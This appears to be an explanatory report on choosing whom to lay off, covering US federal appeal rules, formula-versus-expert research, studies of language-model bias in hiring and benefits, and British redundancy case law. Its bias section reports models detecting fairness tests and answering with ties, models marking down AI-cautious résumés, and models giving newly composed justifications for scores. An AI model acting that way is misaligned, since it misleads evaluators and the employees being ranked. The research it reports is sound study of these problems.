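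3. The employee has 15 days to reply.
4. An OPM adjudicator normally decides on the written record. The employee has no right to discovery, the process for demanding further documents from the other side, and gets a hearing only if OPM considers one necessary.

To win, the employee must prove that the agency broke a layoff law or regulation and that the violation caused the layoff or kept the employee from a materially better outcome. Hale could win by showing that the agency had entered one of Ortiz's 4s as a 5, but probably not by arguing that Ortiz's manager rated too generously. An employee who wins can have the personnel action corrected and receive back pay and legal fees.

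Employees cannot appeal the decision to a court. The director of OPM may reopen any decision before it becomes final. OPM has included some safeguards, such as barring adjudicators who worked for the employing agency in the previous two years and using an administrative law judge when its own staff appeal. Employees can still take separate claims, such as discrimination, to the bodies that handle them.

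OPM's guidance conflicts on whether unionised employees can contest a layoff through a negotiated grievance procedure. The FAQ says nobody may, but Kupor says employees whose union contract covers layoffs generally must use that procedure. An employee who follows the wrong document could miss a 30-day deadline.

OPM defends the move by citing efficiency and cost. It also argued in its Federal Register proposal that Congress had deliberately given employees no right to appeal layoffs to the board. *OPM Reduction-in-Force Appeals Transfer Is Lawful and Necessary* (2026), a Bloomberg Government opinion piece, likewise stresses that Congress set different procedures for different personnel actions.

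The Partnership for Public Service, which had welcomed the emphasis on performance, opposed this change. Its *Comments on Office of Personnel Management Reduction in Force Appeals proposed rule* (2026) argue that OPM lacks the capacity and political independence to judge layoff appeals. OPM says it has enough staff, but FEDmanager's *OPM Releases New Guidance* reports that critics doubt this because OPM's workforce has shrunk by about 30%.

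The concern about independence seems stronger than the one about staffing, which OPM could fix by hiring. OPM now writes the ranking formula, approves late changes to competitive areas, limits how many people may get high ratings, and decides whether an agency applied the formula correctly. Factory workers wanted seniority rules because the foreman had too much control over who stayed. A formula gives less protection against such control when the organisation that writes it also influences the inputs and hears the complaints.

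### Lawsuits and the temporary ban on layoffs

Four unions sued on August 24, 2026 to overturn the appraisal rule and a separate rule on removing employees whom OPM considers unsuitable. According to *Unions* (Wagner, 2026), they argue that OPM is inserting subjective criteria into evaluations and evading the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978. The court scheduled its first case management conference for December 4, according to AFGE (2026), one of the unions. The suit does not challenge the layoff formula, so if the unions win, agencies would still rank people by rating points, but OPM would lose the new power to impose a distribution on those ratings.

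Congress paused new federal layoffs through January 30, 2026, in the law that ended the 2025 government shutdown. Bloomberg Government's *State Department’s Layoffs Violate Shutdown Deal, Unions Say* (2025) reported that when the State Department planned to go ahead with layoffs in December, unions argued that this broke the deal. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California then enforced the pause in its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Enjoining Reductions in Force*. The pause was due to end seven months before the new ranking rule took effect.

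A broader case over the administration's layoffs and reorganisations continues. The Supreme Court lifted an earlier injunction in July 2025 without deciding whether the agencies' plans were lawful, and the coalition behind the case asked for a new injunction in July 2026, according to *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*, a page by NRDC, one of the groups following the litigation. A court could therefore still block a particular round of layoffs, which would help both Hale and Ortiz, but a successful appeal over the ranking would save one of them and get the other laid off instead.

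## Whether a formula, a manager or a language model judges people better

A manager who read Hale's and Ortiz's whole files might reach a different decision from both federal formulas about which of them to keep. Psychologists have compared formulas with that kind of judgment since Meehl's 1954 book. Meehl collected about 20 studies in which clinicians and a statistical formula predicted the same thing, such as whether a parolee would reoffend. The formula did about as well as the clinicians, or better, in all but one study.

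*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) later counted 136 such studies with much the same result. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) measured the gap with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of separate studies. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In many of the others, the two were about equally accurate.

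### Predicting performance at work

Those reviews cover health and behaviour in general. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) covers only work and education, using 25 samples from 17 studies. In each study, experts and a formula predicted the same outcome from the same information, such as test scores and interview ratings, except that the experts could have extra information. Kuncel and colleagues left out formulas whose designers had picked the predictors after seeing which ones worked. They also adjusted for the fact that a formula fits the data used to build it better than it fits new cases.

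For job performance, the formulas' predictions had an average correlation of about 0.44 with the outcome, and the experts' about 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Although the formulas' correlation is more than 50% higher, the practical difference is smaller. If predictions and performance both follow bell curves, the formula would pick the better of two random workers about 65% of the time and the expert about 59%. That difference is well worth having in a layoff of 300 people, but either method would make many mistakes.

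The main weakness of this evidence is that studies usually measure job performance by supervisors' ratings. A formula that appears to predict performance may therefore be partly predicting how supervisors rate people.

Expert judgment still has value, though it tends to be less accurate than a formula given the same facts. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between individual assessments and job performance* (2015) pooled 39 studies in which an assessor weighed several kinds of evidence about a candidate, and found that the assessors' recommendations were useful predictors of job performance (a correlation of 0.28).

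### Why inconsistency costs experts accuracy

Kuncel and colleagues explain the gap with the lens model, a way of analysing judgment that they take from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. A researcher records the facts an expert saw and the judgments the expert made, then estimates how heavily the expert usually weighed each fact. A formula that applies those weights to every case generally predicts better than the expert does, even though the weights come entirely from the expert's own judgments.

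Suppose a manager normally counts output twice as heavily as attendance. Brandt gets 8 for output and 4 for attendance, while Celik gets 6 and 7. The usual weights give Brandt 6.7 and Celik 6.3, so Brandt would keep the job. But Brandt missed a shift the day before the manager opened the file, and the manager counts output and attendance equally for Brandt alone. Brandt's score drops to 6.0, below Celik's, and Brandt loses the job.

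The manager could be right to do this, since a recent absence might matter in a way that the usual weights miss. Meehl accepted that such cases exist. In his example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg. The email in Brandt's file about the operation may be a fact of this kind. But experts identify such exceptions too often. Kuncel and colleagues report that once a good formula has used the available facts, experts' judgments usually add little or nothing to the prediction.

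The formula doesn't have to be sophisticated. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that putting each predictor on the same scale and adding them up, with equal weights, often works about as well as carefully estimated weights. In one of his examples, a university admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with what teachers later thought of the students. An equal-weight sum of test score, earlier grades and the quality of the student's college reached 0.48. (The committee had rejected the applicants it liked least, so Dawes could check only the ones it had let in, which makes its figure look worse.)

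Equal weights work because people who score well on one good predictor tend to score well on the others, so moderate changes in the weights leave most people in roughly the same order. Weights estimated from a small data set can also reflect chance patterns in it. A scheme simple enough for employees to check by hand can therefore work well. The choice of weights still matters near the cutoff, where a change in the German points for marriage was enough to swap Brandt and Celik.

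### Relevant facts and noisy ratings

These studies support combining facts mechanically when the facts suit the aim. The formulas they tested used facts that somebody expected to go with good performance. Seniority rules and the German points schemes have other aims, and the studies don't show that hiring dates identify the best staff.

This evidence applies better to the federal formula, because the formula adds up performance ratings. But a rating reflects the manager who gave it as well as the employee.

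In 2000, Steven Scullen, Michael Mount and Maynard Goff measured how much performance ratings depend on the rater, using ratings of nearly 4,500 managers in two data sets. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager, and the managers also rated themselves. With several raters for each person, the researchers could separate what raters agreed on from each rater's personal tendencies, such as general leniency. Those tendencies accounted for 62% of the variation in ratings in one data set and 53% in the other. The manager's own performance accounted for 21% and 25%.

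These ratings were for developing managers' skills, so nobody's job depended on them. Some differences that look like personal taste may also arise because two bosses see different parts of someone's work. Even so, the results suggest that when staff from several teams are ranked together, each person's place depends largely on how generously their manager rates people.

Taking three ratings, as the federal rule does, helps much less when they all come from one manager. If performance and managers' habits stay the same, the shares from the first data set, with 11% for random error, imply that actual performance would account for about 22% of the variation in a single rating, about 24% in an average of three ratings from one manager, and about 46% in an average of three ratings from different managers. The gain with one manager is small because averaging that manager's ratings reduces only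 the random error.

An employer could instead compare each rating with the manager's average, but that would penalise people on strong teams. A language model that reads the whole file has the same problem as the formula, since the manager who gave Owens a 3 probably also wrote the comments explaining it.

### How well language models pick people

A language model might avoid the expert's main weakness. Concerns about a shift rota wouldn't affect how it assesses Brandt's file, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored freelancers with nearly fixed weights. But fixed weights help only if they are roughly right. To test that, researchers would have to compare models' choices with how people later performed, and such studies are hard to find.

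The nearest substitute is a hiring study, *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), by Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues at Eightfold, which sells hiring software. They gave nine general-purpose models about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs, with names and contact details removed, and compared their results with those of Eightfold's own scoring model. The general-purpose models had an AUC of 0.74 to 0.77, meaning they would rank a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one about three times in four. Eightfold's model had an AUC of 0.85.

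The test counted candidates as "successful" if they got an on-site interview, an offer or the job, so it measured agreement with recruiters, who make the same kinds of mistakes as Kuncel's experts. Eightfold had trained its model on earlier hiring data, while the general models had only a prompt. If recruiters saw Eightfold's scores when choosing candidates, that would also have inflated its results.

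Anzenberg and colleagues then compared how often each model gave candidates of different races an above-median score. For the general models, the lowest group's rate was between 64% and 81% of the highest group's, compared with 96% for Eightfold's model. US regulators treat anything below 80% as a warning sign. But these were real candidates, and their experience and choice of jobs could differ between groups, so the gaps alone do not show that the models treated similar candidates differently.

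### Sex and race

Most researchers look for unequal treatment by giving a model the same application under different names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models this way on about 6,000 real job postings. GPT-3.5, from 2023, called back candidates with typically White names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names, and men 1.9 points more often than women. No model released since 2024 significantly favoured White candidates or men. Several favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.0 points, or women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, one of the newer models, showed no measurable gap by race or gender.

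*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested more capable models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and emergency triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons by race or sex was statistically significant after correcting for multiple testing. In a later, larger hiring test, any ranking penalty was unlikely to exceed about 0.05 places. The lending and triage tests were less precise, and the study used only 12 basic profiles in each field.

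When Vohra and Ravikiran submitted four identical applications under names associated with different races, the result was always a tie. They then asked the models what the request had been for, and the output usually described a test of fairness or bias. They therefore based their conclusions about ranking on less obvious requests, in which the four candidates also differed in quality. An employer that tests a model by submitting one application under four names will probably also get a tie and learn very little from it.

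Models can also give people equal chances of selection but value them unequally. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) asked five older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same work history, education and skills. Estimates were 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested even older models, in experiments that began as a 2024 thesis. Those models were more likely to hire women but mostly offered them less pay.

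Besides different names, Keita's male versions contained words such as "decisive" and the female ones words such as "empathetic". When Keita and colleagues varied these words separately from the names, honorifics and pronouns, the male-coded words raised the salary estimate in every case they tested, while the other cues did so in only about half. This matters for layoffs because personnel files contain many adjectives chosen by managers. Removing Brandt's name would leave them in place, and a model could pass on one manager's stereotypes without reacting to the employee's sex.

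### Age, and rejection by every employer at once

Age bias looks more persistent. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, September 2026) tested ten openly available models, each as a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and as a post-trained model, which has also learned to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. People normally use the post-trained version.

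In each request, Bone and colleagues gave a model one vacancy and two candidates, and the model chose which candidate to call back. They kept one candidate fixed and changed the other's name and graduation date to signal race, sex and age. The requests covered 76 occupations, and half the runs reversed the candidates' order.

All ten post-trained models called back older candidates less often than younger ones, by between 1.2 and 12.7 percentage points. Post-training worsened the age gap by about 3.6 points on average, and eight of the ten models shifted against older candidates. IBM's Granite 4's gap grew from zero to 10 points. The gap may not be entirely about age, because an earlier graduation date on an otherwise identical record may also suggest a slower career.

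Post-training also improved the models' choices in one respect. How well a candidate's skills, past job titles and degree matched the vacancy explained 9.3% of the variation in callbacks for the base models and 16.5% for the post-trained ones. The match only measures similar wording, though, so it doesn't show how well anyone would do the job. In one family of models, Olmo, Bone and colleagues traced both this improvement and the age bias to the same stage of training, in which the model learns from example answers. That makes it harder to remove the age bias simply by skipping a stage.

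Bone and colleagues also examined what could happen when many employers use similar models. They called a candidate systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. If a fair coin toss had replaced each model's preference for each candidate, about 1% of candidates would have met that definition. The figure was 5.6% for base models and 17.3% for post-trained models.

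Most of that rise came from the models agreeing more about whose skills matched the job, and so rejecting the same weak candidates, rather than from discrimination. Skills can't explain the difference between age groups, because the older and younger versions of the candidates had the same skills and job histories. On average, the models excluded 20.1% of the older versions and 14.5% of the younger ones. Across all eight combinations of race, sex and age, the exclusion rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%.

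Human employers discriminate too, but they differ in whom they discriminate against and how much. A person rejected by one firm for being 52 can apply to another that cares less about age. That becomes harder if most firms screen with models that share the same biases. However, the study simulates a market, using ten fairly small models and short, structured profiles. Large commercial models might agree with each other more or less than these did, and real firms write their own prompts.

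An employer can't settle the matter by asking a model for its opinion. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models, in 12 languages, whether they agreed with general statements about hiring, and every model leaned towards older workers. These may not have been the same models, but the contrast is a good reason to test how a model chooses between files instead of asking for its views.

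### Order, wording and repeated runs

A model's ranking can depend on the order in which it receives the files. In tests by Vohra and Ravikiran, the first candidate listed gained an average of 0.11 places in a ranking of four, or about one place in every nine rankings. This effect was at least as large as any difference they found by race or sex. An employer can correct most of it by running the ranking many times, shuffling the files each time, and averaging the results.

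Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their hiring instructions in two ways and detected no effect on the gap between Black and White candidates. They nearly reported an effect by mistake, because the two groups had different applications in the first analysis.

Changing the task can have a much larger effect than changing the words. When Gerszberg and colleagues told their models to give a reason for each answer, the models became 15% to 40% less likely to hire, depending on the names and the rest of the prompt. If the number of layoffs is fixed, such an instruction would change who is laid off only if it lowered some people's ratings more than others and so changed the ranking, but it isn't safe to assume that it would lower them all equally.

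Repeated runs can differ because models usually choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and setting it to zero removes most but not all of the variation. Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores for freelancers rarely changed between runs. People who rank staff in an ordinary chatbot window, as many managers apparently do, usually can't change the temperature and may never run the same files twice.

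Consistency reduces random error but doesn't remove bias. An expert who is right on average but erratic can improve by becoming consistent, as the copies of experts show. But if a model always marks down older workers, running it again would produce the same bias.

### Text that sways a model

Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, rewrote the opening paragraph of 566 résumés without changing the qualifications. One version was enthusiastic about AI, one mentioned using it without taking a view, one did not mention it, and one stressed checking its output and keeping people in charge. They then had seven models choose between two versions of the same résumé, showing each pair in both orders.

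The cautious version lost to every alternative with every model. Against the version that mentioned AI without taking a view, its losses exceeded its wins by 16% of comparisons for Claude 3 Haiku and 81% for Gemini 3 Flash. Enthusiasm did not reliably help, since Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose the version without a view over the enthusiastic one.

These margins exaggerate the likely effect in practice, because a slight preference decides every comparison when two files are otherwise identical. Mao and colleagues found that real differences in qualifications limited the effect. They also reduced it by instructing the model to separate attitudes to AI from merit. But an employer would have to know about this bias to write such an instruction, and few would have thought of it.

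In a layoff, an employee's self-assessment is the equivalent of the opening paragraph. Brandt might sensibly write that nobody should send a customer an AI-generated quote without checking it. A model could rank Brandt lower for that, and Brandt would have no way of knowing. A colleague who had a chatbot polish their own self-assessment might rank higher for no good reason, since other research that Mao and colleagues cite has found that models favour text in their own style.

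Managers have even more scope to sway the result, because they write most of the file. A manager who wants Brandt gone no longer has to pick Brandt directly, as a foreman once did. The manager could write a lukewarm paragraph about Brandt in the spring and leave the selection to the model in the autumn. Ratings in a points scheme can also be slanted, but this is much easier to show than slant in a paragraph, because a rating has only a few possible values and colleagues can compare them.

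### Two tests close to a benefit decision

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models assess requests for help with rent, medical bills and education. In one task, each model divided $10,000 among several people. When the requests differed only in the applicants' names, nearly all the models split the money equally. When the circumstances also differed, the amounts given to White applicants and others differed by an average of $121.

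The stated cause of the need mattered far more. People whose trouble came from outside, such as a layoff after weak sales, got $469 more than people who had made a risky choice. People who had made a risky choice got $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause such as drinking. People who drank got an extra $795 if they had started treatment.

Lukk notes that the public makes similar judgments about who deserves help, and doubts that models should copy them. The objection is stronger for a benefits agency, because the law often bases benefits on need, regardless of blame. A claimant who knew to mention the treatment would do better than one in the same position who did not.

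Lukk also found that the models slightly favoured minority applicants when they rated one request at a time, but slightly disfavoured Asian applicants when they ranked several together. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and triage and did not find it. Both sets of effects were small. Still, if an agency tests a model by having it rate single files and then uses it to rank them, the test did not cover the task the model is used for.

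Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, compared how seven language models, 18 physicians and 17 psychologists judged whether a person needs constant or long-term help because of a limited ability to live independently. Poland's disability system uses this question, and a yes can bring the family substantial support. The models and clinicians judged fictional cases of autism, ADHD and similar conditions, and the models judged each case three times.

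Neither putting the bad news at the start of a case nor attaching an unhappy photograph made a significant difference to people or models. The samples were small, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

Psychologists and physicians understood the question differently. On average, psychologists said yes in 5.4 of ten cases and physicians in 3.7, although both groups rated the people's functioning about equally. The models averaged 3.6. In interviews, most psychologists counted emotional, social and communication needs among the "basic life needs" in the regulation, while most physicians took the phrase to mean eating, dressing and moving about. Nearly all the models' definitions resembled the physicians'.

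Reading the files more accurately would not settle that disagreement, because the disagreement is about what the benefit is for. With human assessors, a claimant's chances depend partly on who is on the panel. If one model replaced them all, it would apply the narrow definition to every claimant, even though no legislator had chosen that definition. Anyone writing a published rule would have to specify which needs count.

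Wodziński and colleagues also report that ratings of functioning were unrelated to decisions on support, for both people and models, and call this inconsistent. That may be too harsh, because they apparently compared judges' totals. This comparison shows that judges who gave lower ratings overall did not approve support more often, but an individual judge could still have approved it mainly in the worst cases.

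### Choosing whom to remove

No published experiment seems to have tested language models on choosing employees for a layoff or deciding whose existing benefit to cut. The evidence comes from hiring and from requests for new support, and much of it concerns models that are no longer current.

| Study | Task | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Anzenberg and colleagues | Matching candidates to jobs | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 v2, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek R1 |
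| Gao and colleagues | Callbacks | GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-oss-120b, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4 31B, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3.5 397B, GLM-5.1 |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Hiring, lending, triage | GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 397B |
| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimates | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, and models from the DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral families |
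| Gerszberg and colleagues | Hiring and pay | Llama 2 (three sizes), Mistral, Gemini, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 |
| Bone and colleagues | Callbacks | Nemotron Nano 3, Granite 4, Gemma 3, Olmo 3, Qwen 3.5, GLM 4, Ernie 4.5, Moonlight, Ministral 3, Falcon H1 |
| Mao and colleagues | Choosing between résumés | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Grok 4.1 Fast |
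| Lukk | Dividing aid | Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large |
| Wodziński and colleagues | Disability support | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3.6 27B |

Nobody appears to have repeated these tests on the strongest models available in December 2026. Findings about race or sex can go out of date quickly, as the change since GPT-3.5 shows. It would also be risky to assume that newer models have lost the age bias, since post-training made it worse in most of the models that Bone and colleagues examined.

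Some of the results should apply fairly directly to layoffs. The ratings in personnel files are already noisy. Listing order should affect a model's judgments whenever it ranks several people together, and tone should affect them whenever it reads free text. Formulas probably outperform experts here too, at least where the employer wants to keep the best performers and has relevant records. Managers' knowledge of their own staff might narrow the gap, though the experts in Kuncel's review included people who knew the jobs and organisations well.

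The results on names are harder to transfer. A name may matter less when the file holds nine years of other information. But that information includes parental leave, sick notes and part-time hours, which a short résumé rarely shows and which can reveal sex or disability more clearly than a name does. A model might also treat a loss differently from an opportunity. Choosing three of ten people to dismiss is the same as choosing seven to keep, so an employer could easily ask for both lists and check whether they are consistent. If they aren't, the ranking depends on how the question was worded.

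A large firm's managers have different prejudices, which partly cancel out across departments, whereas a single model would apply the same prejudices to everybody. Dietz, at 52, could be ranked last by one model and then apply to firms that screen candidates with similar models, which may share its bias.

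## What courts ask of layoff criteria

If Dietz sued over that ranking, the judges would probably leave the scoring to the employer, as British and American courts have mostly done in layoff cases for decades. Courts are much more willing to examine how the employer chose its criteria, whether employees could respond to their scores, and whether the layoffs fell disproportionately on a protected group.

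In Britain, most of these disputes are claims for unfair dismissal. An employment tribunal hears the evidence, and the losing side may appeal on a point of law to the Employment Appeal Tribunal (EAT) and then to the Court of Appeal. The tribunal decides whether the employer acted reasonably in dismissing this person. Even if the tribunal's members would have picked somebody else, they must find for the employer if a reasonable employer could have made the same choice. The Employment Rights Act 1996 contains no general list of acceptable criteria, so most of the detail comes from past cases. The EAT explained in *Joseph De Bank Haycocks v ADP RPO UK Ltd* (2023) that employers may depart from that guidance for a good reason.

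### Criteria that somebody else can check

In *Williams v Compair Maxam* (1982), a company was losing business, and its departmental managers picked the core staff they thought would keep it viable. They went by personal preference, and nobody consulted the union. The first tribunal found this method reasonable, but the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that no properly informed tribunal could have done so.

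The EAT's two lay members, who had experience of industrial relations, set out what a reasonable employer would do where staff had a recognised union. It would give as much warning as possible, try to agree the criteria with the union, and look for other jobs for the people it selected. It would use criteria that somebody else could check against things such as attendance records, efficiency, experience or length of service, rather than relying solely on the selector's opinion.

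In Kaplow's terms, "whoever will keep the company viable" is a standard, not a rule. An employer that asks a language model which two employees the company needs least is using much the same criterion. Nobody could check the model's answer against a record, even if the model were consistent.

*Williams* objects only to criteria that rest solely on opinion, so it does not require a mechanical rule. According to the Court of Appeal for Northern Ireland in *Steven McCormick v Short Brothers plc* (2010), the Employment Appeal Tribunal (EAT) let a tribunal accept quality of work, efficiency and attitude as criteria in *Graham v ABF* (1986). The EAT added that the vaguer the criteria, the more important it is for the employer to consult.

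### Why judges leave the marks alone

British Aerospace assessed about 7,000 people and dismissed 530 of them, of whom 235 claimed unfair dismissal. The company gave the claimants their own scores and assessment notes, but they also wanted the assessment forms of everyone it had kept. In *British Aerospace plc v Green and Others* (1995), the Court of Appeal refused to order the company to hand these over. Lord Justice Waite said that nobody should scrutinise a marking system "officiously" if it is to work. An employer that sets up a fair system and applies it without any obvious sign of unfairness has generally done what the law requires.

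According to XpertHR's *Redundancy*, a summary of the case for employers, a claimant can still get a colleague's form if it is relevant to an issue the claimant has expressly raised. But someone who missed the cutoff by two points may need to see why a colleague scored higher before they can raise a specific issue. The judges' worry about delay was reasonable in a case with thousands of forms, especially as the tribunal was still choosing which sample claims to hear, but it is less convincing for a pool of 16.

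In *Boal and Another v Gullick Dobson Ltd* (1994), the EAT had already rejected a narrower request, from an employee who asked to see the assessments of colleagues in his own pool whom he thought more obvious candidates for dismissal. It held that routinely showing people such assessments would take impossibly long, especially where the numbers were large. US federal employees, by contrast, may inspect the whole register, so Owens could compare all six people's ratings.

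*McCormick* illustrates how reluctant judges are to change a mark. Steven McCormick had worked for the aircraft maker Short Brothers since 1976 and was a quality inspector when he lost his job in 2002. The company scored people on productivity, quality of workmanship, attitude, ability to work unsupervised, and housekeeping, under a system it had agreed with the unions in 1988. McCormick's manager gave him the same productivity score as 21 of his 23 peers and the same quality score as all of them, but 18 of them scored higher on attitude.

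The low mark came from one disagreement. McCormick used drawings to check that parts matched their paperwork, as he always had. The manager encouraged him to use another method but never ordered him to, and both methods fit the company's written procedures. The manager also marked him down on working unsupervised because of this disagreement.

The tribunal called the marks perverse and irrational, and found McCormick's dismissal unfair because the attitude mark had led to it. The Court of Appeal for Northern Ireland reversed the decision. Nobody disputed that McCormick had insisted on his own method, nobody alleged bad faith, and a reasonable manager could take the disagreement into account.

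It would be hard for a court to do otherwise without running the factory itself, but the result is uncomfortable. One minor disagreement counted twice, as Brandt's family emergency might under a formula. The disagreement decided the outcome only because the manager had given nearly everybody the same marks for productivity and quality, and the vaguest criteria decide the ranking when the ones that are easiest to measure don't separate people.

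### When the process makes a dismissal unfair

Judges have been stricter about secrecy. In *John Brown Engineering v Brown* (1997), the employer selected people for layoff using marks it did not disclose, and consulted none of them individually. It offered an appeal, but employees who did not know their marks had nothing to argue against. XpertHR reports that the EAT agreed this made the appeal a sham and that the tribunal could find the dismissals unfair.

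Disclosing the marks may not be enough. In *Pinewood Repro v Page*, Mr Page received his mark on each criterion and learned that he had the lowest scores. He asked how the assessors had arrived at his scores and whether they were the best people to judge, but got no satisfactory answer. The assessors explained the marks only at the tribunal hearing, too late to help him, and the EAT upheld the finding of unfair dismissal. According to theHRDIRECTOR's *Sufficient information must be given to justify scores* (2010), employers need not explain every score, but they must give an employee enough information to challenge it.

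*Pinewood* could cause trouble for an employer that uses a language model. The employer can quickly get a fluent justification of Brandt's score from the model, but the model may have newly composed it rather than described how it produced the score. Brandt would be better served if the employer recorded, when giving each mark, the passages in the file that supported it.

An employer can also act unfairly by trying too hard to be objective. In *Mental Health Care v Biluan* (2013), a care provider scored staff on recruitment-style competency tests and their sickness and disciplinary records. It did not use past appraisals, and the people who ran the tests did not know the staff. Some results surprised managers who had worked with the staff. The Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld the finding of unfair dismissal because the elaborate procedure had excluded the knowledge of people who had seen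 the staff at work.

The tribunal in *Biluan* also criticised the lack of consultation, because staff never received their scores. The Employment Appeal Tribunal thought much of that criticism misplaced, as it later noted in *Haycocks*, but the employer still lost. Judges may therefore reject a whole scoring method even though they rarely correct individual marks. A model that reads only the file could face the same objection if managers know important things that nobody wrote down.

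### One manager and 17 criteria

Joseph De Bank Haycocks was one of 16 recruiters at ADP who all worked for one client, Goldman Sachs. Goldman's demand fell by about half during the pandemic. One manager scored the team from 1 to 4 on each of 17 criteria, which the Employment Appeal Tribunal called entirely subjective. The process then took two months, according to the tribunal's judgment and a later timeline by the law firm Lindsays.

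| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 10 or 11 | The manager finishes scoring, and Haycocks comes last |
| June 18 | ADP decides how many jobs to cut; Haycocks's team will lose two |
| June 30 | ADP tells Haycocks he is at risk and invites questions and alternatives |
| July 8 | Second meeting |
| July 14 | ADP gives him a dismissal letter |
| August 10 | Appeal hearing, by which time he has his own scores |

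A colleague volunteered to leave, so Haycocks was the only one forced to leave. The employment tribunal found his dismissal fair. The Employment Appeal Tribunal disagreed, because ADP had not consulted the workforce early, when consultation could still have changed the plan.

The Court of Appeal restored the original decision in *ADP RPO UK Limited v Haycocks* on October 29, 2024 (Littleton Chambers, 2024). *Redundancy consultation* (Meyer and Larter, 2024) explains that small layoffs do not normally require consultation with the whole workforce. Employers must still consult each affected person while that person can realistically influence the decision. The court called it bad practice to finish scoring before consulting, but this would make the dismissal unfair only if ADP would have refused to revisit the scores. ADP had conscientiously investigated Haycocks's complaints in his internal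 appeal, so he had a real chance to change the result. The Supreme Court refused permission for a further appeal, according to Lindsays.

The weak point in this reasoning is that Haycocks never saw his colleagues' scores, yet the tribunal noted that he had not shown that he should have ranked higher. BDBF's *The Court of Appeal rules on the meaning of a fair redundancy* confirms that ADP gave him only his own score sheet. Totals could range from 17 to 68, and he could not know whether he was one point or twenty points short of keeping his job.

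ADP also had a reason not to change its decision. If Haycocks had won his appeal, the company would have had to dismiss the next person on the list or keep a job it wanted to cut. An honest manager could still have reopened the scores, but an appeal is harder to win after everyone else has been told they are safe.

A tribunal claim affects colleagues less, because employees who win usually receive compensation rather than their old job, so nobody else has to leave. But the tribunal can reduce the award if a fair process would probably have ended the same way. An employee who proves that the employer hid the marks may therefore get little money unless there is also some reason to think the marks were wrong.

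### Points for service under British age law

Seniority is easy to check, but it can disadvantage younger workers. Rolls-Royce had agreed with the union Unite to give each employee one point per year of service when selecting people for layoffs. After Britain introduced regulations against age discrimination in 2006, the company asked the courts whether this was still lawful. Unusually, the employer argued that its own scheme was discriminatory, and the union defended it.

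The Court of Appeal's *Rolls-Royce plc v Unite the Union* (2009) describes two agreements covering the company's Derby factories. Besides counting length of service, the agreements had assessors score employees under five headings, including expertise, versatility and self-motivation. Each heading was worth up to 24 points in one agreement and 20 in the other. Employees lost points for unauthorised absence, and the longest-serving employee won any tie.

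This was a question of indirect discrimination, which British law defines in much the same way as disparate impact. A neutral criterion that disadvantages an age group is lawful only if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A majority of the court held that the service points passed this test. Lord Justice Wall accepted rewarding loyalty and keeping a stable workforce as legitimate aims. He thought the points were a proportionate means because service was only one of many criteria and did not determine the outcome. He also thought the points counted as a "benefit" under an exception for rewards based on length of service.

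The number of criteria is a poor measure of how much any one of them matters. If the four grades under each heading were evenly spaced, moving up a grade would be worth at least five years of service, which would support Wall's view. But if the assessors gave nearly everybody the same grades, as McCormick's manager did for productivity and quality, service could decide most cases. The court had no figures on how the scores varied.

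The court also had little evidence of what younger staff thought. Wall relied partly on the union's statement that they accepted the scheme. Unite had collected supporting emails from members, but only one of those described in the judgment came from someone under 40. Wall was uneasy about ruling on people who had no say in the case, and he left individual employees free to challenge their dismissals.

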